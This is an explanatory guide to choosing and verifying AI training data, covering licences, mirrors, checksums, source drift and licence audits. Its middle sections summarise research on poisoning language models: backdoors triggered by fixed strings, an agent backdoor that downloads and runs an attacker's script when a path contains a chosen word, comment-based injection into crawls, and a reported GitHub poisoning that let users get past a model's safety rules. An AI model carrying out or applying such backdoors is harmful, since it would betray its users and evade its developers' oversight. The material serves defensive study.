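# Choosing and verifying sources of AI training data: licences, mirrors and checksums, and the use of open web and crowdsourced data

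## What a training corpus is made of and how its sources change

A training corpus is all the text, images, sound or other data on which a developer trains an AI model. Most developers assemble theirs largely from sources they do not control, such as websites, archives, publishers, ready-made datasets and groups of contributors. A curator is anyone who selects such data, assembles it into a dataset and publishes it. The curator is often not the developer; a company may train on a collection that a university lab or a few volunteers put together years earlier. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people have done to it since.

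Corpora were once small enough for people to go through by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes the growth from thousands of carefully chosen examples to billions of samples that software gathers from the web. The oldest image collection it examines, PubFig (2010), holds about 60,000 photographs of public figures, while LAION-2B-en (2022) covers 2.3 billion captioned images. Text corpora have grown in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's text alone runs to more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Reading it all without stopping, at 250 words a minute, would take over 50,000 years.

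Developers accepted noisy data because large neural networks cope well with random mistakes, and the noise sometimes even helps them handle unfamiliar inputs. But Carlini and colleagues point out that the same networks are far less robust to deliberate mistakes, even when there are very few.

### The kinds of source

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of what they trained on. The headings in the official form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), give a rough list of sources: public datasets that anyone can download, private datasets under a commercial licence, other private datasets, pages the company crawled itself, data from its users, synthetic data (the output of other AI models) and anything else.

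Licensed archives are the back catalogues of publishers, picture agencies and similar owners, which developers pay or bargain to use. Anthropic answered "yes" under commercial licensing in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ticked "Other" and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives. Public-domain collections consist of works whose copyright has expired or never existed, such as very old books. The form has no separate heading for them. A downloadable library of such works counts as a public dataset, while books that a developer scans itself go in the category for remaining sources. Anthropic mentions "acquired physical texts" there but doesn't say whether they are in copyright.

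Open encyclopedias and open-source code have licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute them. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model from Google, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later text collection. Anthropic took specialised datasets from GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Hugging Face, where people share datasets and models.

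Web crawls are the broadest source. A crawler is a program that fetches a page, then follows its links to fetch more pages. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes its crawls for anyone to download, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained on them. The two companies also run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot respectively. OpenAI gives its collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, so one corpus can contain pages collected about thirteen years apart.

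Some people supply data directly. Crowdworkers label pictures or rank a model's answers for pay, and volunteers upload whole datasets. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals who produced samples of real office work. OpenAI may also train on users' conversations in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on their settings, and Anthropic may use chats if users allow it or send feedback about them.

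### Four forms in which data arrives

Two developers who use the same source can face quite different risks, because how the data is delivered determines who can still alter it after a curator has looked at it.

The simplest kind of dataset is a fixed copy, where the curator publishes the actual files and every user downloads the same ones. YFCC100M, a collection of photographs and videos from the sharing site Flickr, is one example. If a photographer deletes or replaces a picture on Flickr, the dataset stays the same. Only the curator, the operator of the server and anyone who breaks into their systems can change it, but that can be more people than users expect. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, describes a university website that offers datasets for download. The university may have made them, or it may let third parties upload whatever they want.

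Many of the largest image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage curators from hosting them. Each user instead runs a downloader, which fetches whatever is at those addresses at the time. The curator has fixed only the addresses and captions, so a site owner can later replace a picture, as can anyone who buys the domain name after it lapses. In split-view poisoning, an attacker makes such a replacement after the curator has visited the address and before a user downloads the picture.

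The contents of a dataset can vary even when nobody attacks it. *Theia* (2026) describes a project that wrote captions for Incidents1M, a dataset distributed as a list of labelled image URLs. The team wanted exactly 100,000 intact images, so whenever a link failed permanently, its software drew a replacement from the 1.7 million remaining URLs. Another team using the same method a year later would probably get a somewhat different set of 100,000 images under the same dataset name.

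A periodic snapshot is a copy of a changing source as it stood at a stated time. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies for download, twice a month according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries. Volunteers undo most vandalism on the live site quickly, but they can't change a snapshot once it exists, so a bad edit that is present when the copy is made stays in it. Someone who knows the timetable can make an edit just before the copy, which is called frontrunning poisoning. The risk therefore comes from people who can edit a page shortly before it is copied. Common Crawl's releases are also snapshots, but most of the pages in them have no volunteers checking for bad edits.

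In a live crawl, the developer's own software fetches pages that no curator has reviewed. The owner of a page, or anyone else who can post on it, can change it right up to the fetch and again before the next one. The NSA notes that crawled data has no original, approved version to compare it with.

A crawler may also get something other than what a human visitor sees. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched thousands of pages over three days in October 2026. Of the responses that the server reported as successful, 20.9% were automatically labelled as lacking the page's main content. They held empty page frames, tests for robots, refusals, error messages or fragments of the text. A closer review of a sample suggests the labels overcount somewhat. The rate for a training crawler may well differ, because Zhang was studying AI assistants that read pages on demand and used a simple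 program that does not run a page's scripts. Still, a crawler that relies only on the server's success code will collect a fair number of responses that lack the page's main content.

### Licence, mirror, version, checksum, manifest

A licence sets the terms on which a rights holder lets others use a work. The European Commission warns that a dataset anyone can download for free may still contain works whose licences restrict or forbid training.

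A mirror is a complete copy of a source, controlled by the developer or another party it trusts. A version is one fixed release of a dataset, with its own name or date. Version pinning means naming that exact release instead of "the latest". Companies often omit the version when they describe their data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, reports that most companies say they use Common Crawl but not which version. Common Crawl releases new versions as it collects more pages, so outsiders who don't know the version cannot work out which pages a model learned from.

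A checksum is a short value that a program computes from data in order to reveal changes. Simple kinds catch accidental damage, such as a download that broke off halfway. Against deliberate tampering a developer needs a cryptographic hash, and "checksum" on its own will mean one of these from now on. The usual choice is SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The same input always gives the same 64. For the words "hello" and "Hello" they are:

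```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

The inputs differ by only one letter, yet the outputs agree in just three of 64 places, about as many as two random strings would. A checksum therefore can't be used to tell how much a file has changed, since a missing comma and a different book both produce a mismatch. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody could feasibly construct a second file with the same value, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical.

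A manifest is a list of every item in a dataset with its checksum, origin, date and licence. A single checksum over the whole dataset can show that something in it has changed. With a manifest, the developer can find out which items changed, then drop or replace them and keep the rest.

### Drift, harmless and malicious

Drift is any change in what a source serves after somebody first collected it. NSA guidance uses the similar term "data drift" differently, to mean a shift in the inputs that a deployed system receives, for example when a feed switches from miles to kilometres. The remedy for data drift is usually to retrain the model on newer data. The agency also suggests that gradual change points to data drift and abrupt change to an attack. This rule of thumb does not apply to sources, because a website can change abruptly for harmless reasons, such as recompressing all its pictures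 overnight.

Harmless drift is very common. Carlini and colleagues had the original image files from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses. When they fetched the same 3.3 million addresses again in 2023, about 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, which can happen if a site simply resizes, crops or recompresses a picture, or replaces it with a sharper version.

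No original files were available for LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, so the comparison used a software measure of visual similarity. About 175 million images differed five months after release, and 183 million differed four months later. If pictures changed at a steady pace, the second interval should have added far more than 8 million. Part of the first jump may come from the strict similarity threshold, or from differences in how each download processed the pictures, so it is better not to treat the 175 million as a rate of decay.

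Web pages also change or disappear after they are cited. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites a 2016 study in which more than 75% of web references pointed to content that had changed since it was cited, and a 2017 study of doctoral theses that found a share nearer 50%. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that 12.4% of links to published datasets used for testing recommendation software were dead. A dead link can be mistaken for a changed page if the server returns a successful response without the real content. For web pages cited as sources for expert-checked claims, Zhang measured silent drift of 21.9% when every successful response counted as the real page, and 5.8% after excluding responses with no real content. The *Theia* team had the same problem with images, because a downloader that doesn't check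 what it receives will save a site's error page under a name ending in .jpg.

Some drift is an improvement, as when a Wikipedia editor corrects a wrong date, and some is an attack. Data poisoning means putting material into training data in order to change how the resulting model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, defines it more broadly as any attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The poisoner can work through the same channels as harmless drift, by replacing a picture or editing an article, and the checksum fails in the same way for both. Some cases fall between the two. Carlini and colleagues found a lapsed domain in Conceptual Captions 3M that a speculator had bought, and it returned an advertisement for every picture requested.

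### Integrity and trustworthiness

Checksums, mirrors and pinned versions help establish only whether data is the same as before, which is its integrity. Trustworthiness is whether the data was any good to begin with, but official language tends to use "integrity" for both. The NSA's definition, borrowed from the US intelligence agencies, has two parts. The first is the degree to which people can trust data because of its origin and history. The second, for data in transit, is the degree to which it "has verifiably not been changed unexpectedly", and a checksum can establish only this part.

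An integrity check confirms only that a copy is unchanged, so it can pass bad data and reject improvements. A mirror of a Wikipedia snapshot that caught a vandal's edit will pass every check. Abeba Birhane and colleagues found pornography, images of rape and racist slurs in LAION-400M, and an exact copy preserves all of that. A corrected article or a sharper photograph fails the check, even though it is better than what it replaced. Sherman makes a similar point about standard security measures. Access controls and encryption protect stored data against theft and tampering, but they don't remove data that was already poisoned when it arrived, so developers also have to filter the content.

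Integrity is much easier to verify than trustworthiness, which has no test comparable to a checksum recorded at the right time. A curator could look at each of a few thousand examples, but developers with trillions of tokens rely on automatic filters and spot checks. The NSA calls filtering malicious and inaccurate data at this scale "a best-effort endeavor". For most of the corpus, developers therefore judge the source instead of the data, largely by considering who could have altered its contents and whether anyone would have noticed.

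## Assessing a source: who can alter it and how much alteration matters

A developer can judge a source without reading much of it, mainly by answering five questions. The developer should answer them for each source before collection starts.

1. Who can write to the source? This means everyone whose words or pictures end up in the files, often far more people than the owner and staff. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and found them on 3.4%.
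2. How long does a bad change survive? Volunteers soon revert most vandalism on Wikipedia, but a false claim on an abandoned blog may stay there for years.
3. Can outsiders predict when the developer will collect the data?
4. Who reviews changes? Editors who read an article before it appears offer more protection than volunteers who read it afterwards, and plenty of sites have neither.
5. Who answers for errors? Ideally this is a named organisation that has signed a contract and will tell its customers when it finds something wrong.

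Timing matters mainly when bad changes are soon removed, as in frontrunning poisoning. If nobody removes a bad change, the attacker doesn't need to know when snapshots are taken. By the same reasoning, the NSA advises sites such as Wikipedia to adopt any reasonable measure that forces an attacker to keep control of the data for longer before a snapshot.

Here are the answers for four common sources:

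| Source | Who can write to it | How long a bad change survives | Can outsiders predict collection? | Who reviews changes | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed news archive | The publisher's staff and freelancers, and anyone who breaks into its systems | Until a reader or editor notices; in old articles, perhaps indefinitely | Rarely, since the two companies arrange delivery in private | Editors, mostly before publication | The publisher, to its readers and under the contract |
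| Dated Wikipedia dump | Almost anyone, until Wikipedia makes the copy | Usually briefly on the live site, permanently in the dump | Yes, copies follow a known timetable | Volunteers, after the edit appears | Nobody under contract; volunteers correct the live article but not the dump |
| List of image addresses | The owner of each site, and whoever buys its domain after it lapses | As long as the site's owner likes | They don't need to, because any download after the change will pick it up | Nobody, unless the curator checks the addresses again | The curator, for the list but not for the pictures |
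| Fresh web crawl | Page owners, commenters and anyone who breaks into a site | Until the page's owner notices and cares | Often not, but a lasting change only has to be there when the crawler comes | For most pages, nobody but the owner | Nobody |

The answers for the news archive are based on how publishers normally work, because research on poisoning has concentrated on Wikipedia, address lists and crawls. They apply only if the archive holds nothing but articles. If it includes readers' comments or paid advertorials, many more people can write to it, and the developer should ask the publisher to leave those out.

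A source's safety depends on how long an alteration can last and how much of the source it can affect, as well as on how many people can make one. A Wikipedia vandal has only a short window before each copy is made, while the few people who can change a picture on an image list can leave the replacement up indefinitely. A news archive probably has the fewest writers, but a single stolen staff password might let an attacker alter thousands of old articles that no editor will reread.

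### How many bad documents it takes

None of this would matter much if an attacker had to supply a large part of the corpus. Research on poisoning used to assume that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data. In a 2024 study, Yiming Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker control of 0.1% of the pretraining data, the text used in a model's first and longest stage of training. Under that assumption, very large corpora are largely protected by their size, because 0.1% of 100 trillion tokens is 100 billion tokens, or tens of millions of documents.

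*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presented evidence against it. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, so the smallest model received 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the number of tokens given by that rule. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

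The researchers implanted a backdoor: the model acts normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Here the trigger was a fixed string of characters, and the model was meant to respond with gibberish. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To test each model, they gave it 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of its output. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

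The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, every model size ended training with a rise of more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, which made no visible difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the pattern was specific to gibberish. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, adding poisoned examples to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples used in training and hardly at all on the rate. However, each poisoned example was less effective when many appeared in the same training step.

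Fine-tuning, a later and much shorter round of training, gave similar results. In one experiment the team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger. Raising the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples they needed. In the curves they fitted to the fine-tuning runs, the required number grows with log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. This function rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 (in natural logarithms) as n goes from 1,000 to 100,000. The fit for Pythia did not depend on n at all, though the shape of such curves depends a good deal on which formulas the fitting software may try.

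These experiments leave many questions unanswered. The largest corpus was 260 billion tokens, while GPT-6 Astra's text alone is at least 38 times that. The team chose simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, partly because it could measure them during pretraining. It also put the poisoned documents straight into the corpus, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past a crawler and the developer's filters.

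Further training also weakened the backdoors they planted. Clean text weakened the German switch slowly, while 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers removed it almost completely from Pythia. The second test favoured the defender, though, because the extra training targeted exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it.

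### Harder behaviours and real pipelines

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a behaviour that an attacker would want: an AI agent that types commands on a user's computer would download and run a script from the attacker's website. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then put each model through the usual later stages of training on clean data, which were imitating good answers, learning from human preferences, and practising command-line tasks with a reward for success.

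When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 short documents, the backdoor survived all of this. The trigger was a folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the prompts with such a path, and on average in 50.9% of single tries. Without a trigger it almost never did so, and its scores on ordinary tasks showed no sign of the backdoor.

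Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, with one run of each, and the attack's success rate after the final stage was 0% every time. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger, a string of rare characters, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report aimed at the US government, goes further than the experiments do when it takes the Souly result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size".

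The results from Hu and colleagues do not re-establish the percentage rule either. In their main runs, all three models trained on the same number of poisoned documents in a corpus of the same size, so these runs cannot distinguish the effect of a fixed count from that of a fixed share. The additional runs varied the corpus, but their results are too erratic to settle the question. With the rare-character trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents worked on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest.

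The form of the poisoned documents may matter more than their exact number. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note on a routine software fix, worked far better than imitation chat transcripts (92.7% against 3.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model). Filtering for strange text would catch little in such documents, so the developer depends more on knowing who could have written them.

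Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attacker could get poisoned text into a corpus by commenting on web pages. They simulated posting a comment on randomly chosen crawled pages, then ran the pages through a typical sequence of text extraction and filtering. About 0.13% of attempts would reach the training data, mostly because few pages accept comments and the filters discard most of those that do. At this rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try about 190,000 pages. The researchers consider that feasible with automated commenting, which makes an organised campaign more likely than an individual acting on a whim.

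Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish poison, so it might also disrupt the 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues. But it kept about two thirds of planted false claims.

Graf and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found opposite effects of model size on implanted behaviours. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect and the 709-million-parameter model kept under 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. The two groups implanted different behaviours and used different later training, and either difference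 could explain the gap. Nobody has yet run the comparison at the size of a current commercial model.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from China, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model came to believe 8% of the facts with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. These figures come from fine-tuning, so they can't be carried over to a full pretraining corpus, but they suggest that an attacker gains very little from more repetition once there are hundreds of documents per fact.

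### What a smaller unvetted share achieves

The poisoned documents in the Souly experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, or 4.2 parts per billion of a 100-trillion-token corpus. If the documents averaged 1,150 tokens, the total would be 287,500 tokens, or about 3 parts per billion. Either total is a few novels' worth of text. Applying the result to a corpus this large is an extrapolation, because 100 trillion tokens is nearly 400 times the largest amount that Souly and colleagues tested.

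Suppose the fixed count does hold, and a developer cuts the unvetted share of such a corpus from 50% to 1%. The risk falls by less than fiftyfold, because the remaining 1% is still a trillion tokens, enough for about 600 million documents of 1,680 tokens, and the attacker needs only 250. If the attacker knows or guesses which unvetted sources are left, the task is no harder than before.

Using fewer unvetted sources does give attackers fewer ways in, and this can help a lot against an attacker who can't tell which sources will be kept. If the developer drops 49 out of every 50 unvetted sources more or less at random, about the same share of the poisoned documents scattered across them disappears too. The attacker would then have to place 12,500 documents to keep 250 or, on the estimate from Graf and colleagues, try to comment on nearly 10 million pages instead of 190,000. The amount of protection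 depends largely on whether outsiders can tell which sources remain. They often can, because developers are well known to favour Wikipedia and public code.

The fixed count also applies only to planted behaviours. A model can simply get worse because much of its data is bad, and there the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text compared with an otherwise identical clean model. The results roughly followed a power law:

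Δ ≈ C · ε^a

C is a constant, and the exponent a varied with the model's size and training time. If bad data makes up a fixed proportion of the unvetted part, cutting that part to a fiftieth of its size divides the damage by 50^a, which is 50 when a is 1 but only about 7 when a is 0.5.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers, whereas a textbook argument predicts that a is 2. In that argument, a fully trained model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley, a little poison shifts it sideways by an amount proportional to ε, and the error near the bottom rises with the square of the shift. Some part of this argument must be wrong for language models. Halder and colleagues suspect that models learn much of what they know from rare, extreme examples. They derived the exponent exactly for a form of linear regression, a much simpler model, in which q describes how quickly examples become rarer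 as they get more extreme. The exponent is q/(q+2) with limited data per parameter and 2 − 2/q with ample data. For q = 2 that gives 0.5 and 1. It is still only a hypothesis that real language models follow these formulas, but the finding that overall damage grows with the poisoned share comes from actual training runs.

Vetting more of the corpus therefore improves its general quality fairly dependably, but is a much less dependable way to protect against a targeted attack. That protection depends on how easily an attacker can write to the weakest remaining source.

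### The two main government guides

Two official documents advise developers on how to choose sources. The older, a joint sheet that the NSA and its partners issued in May 2025, recommends that organisations use only data from authoritative sources "to the extent possible" and record where all of it came from. It advises against using web crawls at all if an organisation lacks the resources to check them for malicious or inaccurate material. Buyers of data should also "strongly consider" asking the supplier for a formal certificate that the data contains no known compromised material.

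The Australian government released the newer one, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It too recommends trusted and reputable providers. Developers should then quarantine outside data on isolated machines and scan it automatically for malicious content, signs of poisoning and hidden watermarks. Only data that passes should move to the organisation's own systems.

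The NSA sheet and the eight-nation guide are both advisory, so a company that trains on an unchecked crawl breaks no rule in either. The NSA sheet is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The eight-nation guide lets each organisation decide which measures to apply, based on its own risk assessment.

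Neither guide explains what makes a source authoritative or trusted, and the five questions are meant to fill that gap. The NSA doubts that such judgements work for web crawls, and calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". The objection is fair, because nobody can answer five questions for each of millions of websites, and answers for a crawl as a whole will describe a typical page and miss the exceptions.

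Some of the advice also looks weaker after the past year's research. The NSA suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" the bad examples. In the Souly experiments, mixing in over 20 times more clean data during training did not have this effect, although clean training after the poisoned part weakened the backdoor somewhat. Quarantine is good protection against malware hidden in a download. Automated scanning should catch long runs of gibberish, but it is much less likely to catch the plain prose that worked best for Hu and colleagues.

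The guides offer less evidence than their tone suggests. The NSA sheet bases its warnings about web-scale datasets on "2023 investigations by various industry professionals", but the reference leads to a single paper, by Carlini and colleagues, which showed that poisoning such datasets was cheap and practical. The eight-nation guide goes further, saying that joint work on AI data security has confirmed that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". The link leads to guidance with the same title as the NSA sheet, and that sheet names no incident. The guide also mentions 2025 research in which several organisations had fallen victim to poisoning, but does not say who did the research.

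Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public GitHub repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, was trained on those repositories, and users could then get past its safety rules. The source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so this is the attacker's own version of events. If it is accurate, the attack needed only one person with the ability to publish code.

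## Checking the licence and what it says about trust

A developer also has to find out whether it may use a source. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or takes a photograph, so anyone who wants to copy it needs permission unless the law makes an exception. That permission usually takes the form of a licence, which only the rights holder or someone acting for them can grant. Many mistakes come from relying on a licence attached by someone who had no right to grant it.

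### The steps of a check

The check starts with finding the rights holder. For a novel this is usually the author or the publisher. For a forum thread it is everyone who posted, and the site can pass on only the rights that its users gave it. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that most dataset developers seem to assume they alone own what they make, although ownership depends on where the data came from and how much they changed it.

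The developer then has to distinguish the licence on a collection from the licences on its items. One large server for scientific preprints releases every abstract under CC0, a standard copyright waiver, but each author chooses the licence for the paper itself. A developer who assumes that CC0 also covers the papers will copy many that it has no permission to use. Similarly, a licence on a list of image addresses covers only the list, not the images.

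The next step is to check the licence's conditions. Mahari and colleagues sorted licences by whether they limit use to non-commercial or academic purposes, whether they require credit to the source, and whether they require anything derived from the work to carry the same licence (share-alike). If several licences applied to one dataset, they used the strictest condition in each category. Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences, includes these conditions in the licence names: CC BY requires credit, CC BY-SA adds share-alike, and NC forbids commercial use. Permissive software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice.

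Some datasets also come with contract terms. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and these terms made up 12.3% of the licences that Mahari and colleagues recorded. It is disputed whether such terms bind someone who never agreed to them and got the output from a third party.

After reading the conditions, the developer traces the item back to its first publication, because a licence label on a hosting site may come from whoever uploaded the copy. Mahari and colleagues accepted a label on Hugging Face only if the dataset's creator had added it.

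Finally, the developer records the licence text, where and on what date it appeared, and who published it. Publishers can change their terms later, and the developer's own software may delete this evidence. The filters for the Common Pile, a large text collection, removed boilerplate such as page numbers and licence statements from documents. Anyone who cleans text this way should store the licence separately, ideally in the manifest.

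### How the Common Pile's curators chose their sources

The Common Pile v0.1 is a useful example because its curators explained most of their choices. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and about a dozen partners released it in 2025 after two years of work. It contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, government documents, wikis and old books.

The Common Pile's curators consulted legal experts and adopted the Open Knowledge Foundation's definition of "open", according to *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI's post announcing the collection. Under this standard, anyone must be free to use, study, change and redistribute the work for any purpose. CC BY, CC BY-SA and the permissive software licences meet the standard, while licences that forbid commercial use or changes do not.

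The curators chose such a broad standard partly because no widely used licence mentions AI. They had to rely on general wording, such as the permission in CC BY 4.0 to use a work "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter created". That reading is sensible, but developers still have to decide how to credit millions of authors and whether a model trained on share-alike text must itself carry a share-alike licence.

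Public domain works caused a different problem, because the public domain is a legal status, not a licence. The status varies between countries, and often nobody can prove it conclusively. EleutherAI found that only a minority of such works carry a machine-readable mark. The curators selected many books by date, taking those published in the United States before 1929. The relevant notice for US government documents was somewhere in a website's small print.

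They used different evidence for different sources:

| Source | Why the curators accepted an item | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | A Creative Commons notice on the page, then a manual check of the domain | 463 of the 1,000 largest domains, and all smaller ones |
| YouTube | A manual check of the channel | Channels that did not consistently publish their own material |
| Wikis that volunteers had archived | The licence in the archive's records | Wikis that seemed to hold many song lyrics or transcripts |
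| Program code | Licences that software detected | Repositories with any licence that wasn't open |
| Discussions on GitHub | The licence of the repository | Threads from about 9 million of 19 million repositories |
| Datasets for fine-tuning | The Data Provenance Initiative's records | Text by AI models, and text from outside recognised public-domain sources |

Several of these exclusions were due to licence laundering, which means republishing someone else's work under a licence that the republisher had no right to grant. A fan who types out a song's lyrics on a wiki can't license them under CC BY-SA, even if the page carries that notice. The curators considered the practice rampant on YouTube, where any uploader can select CC BY for a video, so they did not rely on the label. They picked more than 2,000 channels by hand, which gave them over 470,000 hours of speech to transcribe.

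A licence notice on a web page does not prove that the licence covers all of the page's text. The curators used software to search 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 notice. Because a notice may apply only to one photograph on the page, they then looked at the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text and kept the 537 where they could confirm that the licence covered all of the text. A developer who relied on the search alone would have included the other 463. Some of those may have been properly licensed, since the curators dropped every domain they could not confirm.

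Software also misses genuine licences. Many sites display the Creative Commons badge as an image, which a text search can't detect. Others use wording that no program can interpret reliably, such as "Licensed under MIT-ish terms" or "All rights reserved / CC-BY". Code is the main exception, because good tools exist for detecting its licences.

But the curators couldn't check everything by hand. They took in roughly 330,000 volunteer-archived wikis, relying on the archive's records, and then removed the suspicious ones. The Common Pile is much better documented than an ordinary crawl, but parts of it still depend on labels that nobody verified individually.

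### What audits of licence labels have found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning experts, carried out the first large audit of dataset licences, publishing results in 2023 for 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models. Most had no licence listed on the three sites checked that host or index datasets: 72% on GitHub, 69% on Hugging Face and 70% on Papers with Code. The group searched the original papers and the authors' pages, and reduced the share without a licence to about 30%. Much of the missing information had been lost as people copied and repackaged the datasets.

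The team also reported that the three sites described licences too permissively in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases. These figures treat a missing label as more permissive than a non-commercial licence. Counting only cases where a site displayed a definite licence looser than the auditors' finding, the shares fall to about 9%, 16% and 2%. Most of the reported errors on GitHub and Papers with Code were missing labels. By contrast, Hugging Face had labels for only 569 of the datasets, and 288 of those labels, about half, were too loose. The auditors suspected that contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

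Sources differ on what a developer should do when a dataset has no licence. Mahari and colleagues argued that the creators of such a dataset have imposed no conditions, so a developer can often treat it as usable for commercial purposes, depending on the country and the developer's appetite for risk. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, start from the default rule of copyright, under which nobody but the author has permission. The default rule is the safer guide, because a missing licence does not grant permission. The more relaxed view can still be right in a particular case, if the person who compiled the dataset owns nothing in it or the law allows the use anyway.

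Newer audits follow licences from a dataset to the models trained on it, and on to the software that uses those models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) was the first to trace this whole route, covering nearly 140,000 software repositories. In February 2026 Jewitt and colleagues checked whether permissive licence labels came with the documents those licences require. Of 1,015 datasets labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, only 3.5% included the full licence text, and 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% for software on GitHub. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, seven had both.

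A missing licence file is a less serious fault than a false label. If the real owner of a dataset tags it "MIT", there is little doubt about what they meant. But users can't pass on a notice that was never there, and Jewitt and colleagues warn that the licence might then not cover the users' use of the data. A developer can often fix this by asking the publisher to add the file.

A second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), examined how licence labels change along 232,270 routes from a dataset through a model to an application. On 62.3% of these routes, at least one item had no declared licence. One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 applications use. It is labelled Apache 2.0, but of the 21 datasets its makers list as training data, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

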